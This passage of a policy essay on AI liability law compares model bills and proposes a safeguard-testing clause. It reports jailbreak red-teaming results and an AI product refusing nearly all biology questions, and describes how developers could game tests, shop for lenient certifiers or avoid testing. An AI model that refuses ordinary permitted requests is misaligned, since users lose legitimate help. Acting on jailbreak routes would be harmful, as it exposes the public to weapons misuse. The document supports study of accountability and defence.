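The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could not avoid liability even by proving that its safeguards were excellent. The thresholds are close to those in Illinois SB 3444, but under that bill a developer could have defeated victims' claims by pointing to a published protocol.

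The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Its bill would not help the neighbor, whose single injury is far below the bill's threshold, but the institute also offers a companion bill on product liability, which responds to courts' uncertainty about whether an AI model is a product (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Trahan released a draft of another liability bill, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. It covers harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and so backs both outside testing and liability, a combination supported by Shavell's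 model.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill that, Stanciuc reports, would make developers liable if they don't set reasonable limits on how well their models can hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, adds that the liability would be both civil and criminal. Like the "reasonable safeguards" in Utah's HB 276, "reasonable limits" could mean either that the model refuses or that there is evidence the refusal works.

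A group of senators is also negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers would have to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A court might accept documents as proof of that goal, or it might ask whether the design was effective. The government could block the release of certain models. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Their draft would override state AI laws, possibly including the new ones in California and Illinois.

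The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," Stanciuc reports. But the laws the administration is relying on may be too narrow. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who say there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be or who pays when an agent causes harm.

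Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. Liability also avoids the need to design a test that developers can learn to pass. But victims still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan's warning about over-refusal also applies, especially if liability extends to ordinary misuse.

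| Design | Who tests | Attacker's budget | Testing after updates | Limit on blocking harmless requests | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | FAR.AI now; a statute could name others | 1,000 random and 500 expert attacks, none adaptive | New flagship models | None | Statute would decide |
| Sliding presumption | Statute would decide | Tries or hours until a jailbreak works | Statute would decide | None unless added | Moves to the victim as safeguards get stronger |
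| Private certifiers | Licensed certifier | Certifier decides | Yearly audit | Certifier decides | Victim would probably have to prove recklessness or another exception |
| Audits | Independent auditor | Auditor decides | Reviews after major changes, with continuous monitoring | None | Statute would decide |
| No shield | Developer, if it chooses | None set | Developer decides | None | Victim proves harm and its cause; also carelessness under the Senate draft |

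### A model clause

None of these designs sets a firm limit on over-refusal, and only FAR.AI's specifies the attacks. A legislature could combine their best features in a short clause:

A statute could require courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care against misuse in a domain, such as chemical weapons, if the developer proves that the version involved passed a safeguard test within the previous 90 days and that no later change weakened its safeguards. An agency would choose a tester by lot, and the tester would attack the product that customers use, with requests and attacks the developer has not seen. The product would pass if 1,000 random attacks and 40 hours of adaptive attacks by experts produced no universal jailbreak, no more than 5 percent of the experts' attempts produced a harmful answer, and the product blocked, or diverted to a weaker model, no more than 10 percent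 of harmless requests in the domain. A claimant could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew, or should have known, of a serious bypass and failed to take practical steps against it. A frontier developer without a current pass would have to prove that it took reasonable care. The claimant could obtain the results of every test, including failed and abandoned ones.

These numbers are illustrative. Forty hours would be a demanding standard, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed at most about 7 hours for the models that Davies described in 2025. But newer products might pass, because outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The 5 percent limit matters because someone who wants one recipe doesn't need a jailbreak that works on a whole domain. If testers got the same rates as Gray Swan in November,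 GPT-6.2 Astra would meet this limit for chemical and biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon would narrowly miss it for both.

In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed the test in chemistry because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both there. If the neighbor's poisoner had used either model, its developer would have had to prove it had been careful. Both models withstood FAR.AI's attacks in biology, so their developers might have received the presumption there if the models had also met the other conditions. Fable 5 would have exceeded the limit on over-refusal in biology at launch, since it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic could still have released it, but without the presumption in biology.

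Suppose the chatbot in the neighbor's case passed the test a month before the poisoning. She obtains the company's records and finds that a user had reported the same disguise three weeks earlier and nobody had acted on it. With that evidence she rebuts the presumption, and the court decides the case under ordinary negligence. If the disguise had instead been new and the company had no reason to know about it, she would probably lose despite her injury. Strict liability would avoid that outcome, but a developer would then gain less from proving its safeguards worked.

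### How developers could game the tests

Developers already learn from published attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because companies patch the exact versions that circulate widely. FAR.AI suggests generating millions of its attacks to help developers build safeguards. Such training helps the public if it stops a whole method, but it can also raise a score while small variations of the attacks still work. A tester could check for this by comparing results on published and secret attacks. If 1 percent of the published attacks succeed and 30 percent of the secret ones do, the published score is nearly worthless. Fixed minimums and sliding scales are the most vulnerable to this narrow training, because developers know exactly what the law measures.

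Letting developers choose their certifier creates a different problem. Suppose that a weak product has probability q of passing with any one certifier, and that the developer can try m of them and hide its failures. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If a developer can apply to three certifiers, a product with a 30 percent chance of passing each one has a 66 percent chance of getting at least one certificate. That is above the 62.5 percent limit in the invented example, so the developer would no longer have enough reason to pay for robust layers. Ball's threat to revoke licenses discourages lax certification only if the certifier gets caught, probably after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and new ways of paying auditors so that they depend less on the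 companies they examine. Assigning testers by lot and disclosing every failure, as the model clause does, would remove most of the opportunity to shop for a lenient certifier.

Secret tests can leak. FAR.AI shared an unredacted report with the companies before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. That is sensible for a safety project, but a legal test could not reuse the same material afterward. Replacing it takes work: for half of its 360 requests, FAR.AI paid outside specialists to check that each was realistic and clearly harmful, with two specialists rating each request. A testing agency would need a steady supply of new requests and should retire old ones after the developer sees them.

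Audit results also go out of date. Ball writes that developers update their models almost weekly, yet proposes auditing them only once a year, so about fifty versions could pass between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An automated test using random attacks after each update could help by showing experts where to look. For Gemini and Grok, random attacks did best in almost the same domains as the expert's attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten comparisons), although two weak products are a small sample.

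Finally, a developer that expects to fail may avoid being tested. Voluntary certification cannot prevent this, since companies with weak safeguards can stay out. Under the model clause, a developer whose test is missing or failed must prove that it was careful. But a failed test would also give plaintiffs useful evidence, so some developers might still prefer to have no result. Ramakrishnan's proposal for extra damages when a company fails to investigate a risk would make that choice less attractive. Strict liability would largely solve the problem for companies that can pay, because a developer that didn't test its product would still owe full damages.

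### Small developers and open-weight models

Testing a product with automated attacks is fairly cheap, but a start-up may not be able to afford expert hours and specialist reviewers. The model clause partly avoids this problem by shifting the burden of proof only for frontier developers. A small company that builds a travel chatbot on a larger firm's model could also rely on that firm's test results, unless it had retrained the model or removed any safeguards. It would then need a new test, but only in the domains the change affected. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill goes further by exempting start-ups, universities and companies that deploy other firms' models. The bill would also cancel contracts that make those companies cover a frontier developer's losses.

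Open-weight models are a harder problem because users can remove the safeguards after the model has passed the test. To prepare its study, FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write dangerous requests. It used open-weight models to rate them because commercial models often refused. A test of the original model's refusals would therefore reveal little about what a determined user could do.

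Testers should remove these models' refusals, then measure how much each model helps with a dangerous task beyond what other tools provide. If a model adds almost nothing, the developer has a good argument that releasing it was reasonable. If it would greatly help a novice make a weapon, the developer should not be protected by any score on a refusal test. This approach uses Anthropic's capability criterion and carries the same risk that each new release makes the next one look harmless by comparison. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a certain date, would reduce that risk but need updating.

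The Future of Life Institute would make developers of open-weight models liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving modified versions. Ball objects that almost any liability rule would amount to strict liability for these developers, because a company that keeps control of its model can always take more precautions than they can. He thinks the benefits of open models, such as competition and scientific research, probably outweighed their added risks in 2025, but this could change as models become more capable. A capability test would answer part of the objection, because a developer could avoid liability by showing that its model added little danger. It would not help a developer whose model is both very useful and very dangerous, since nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.
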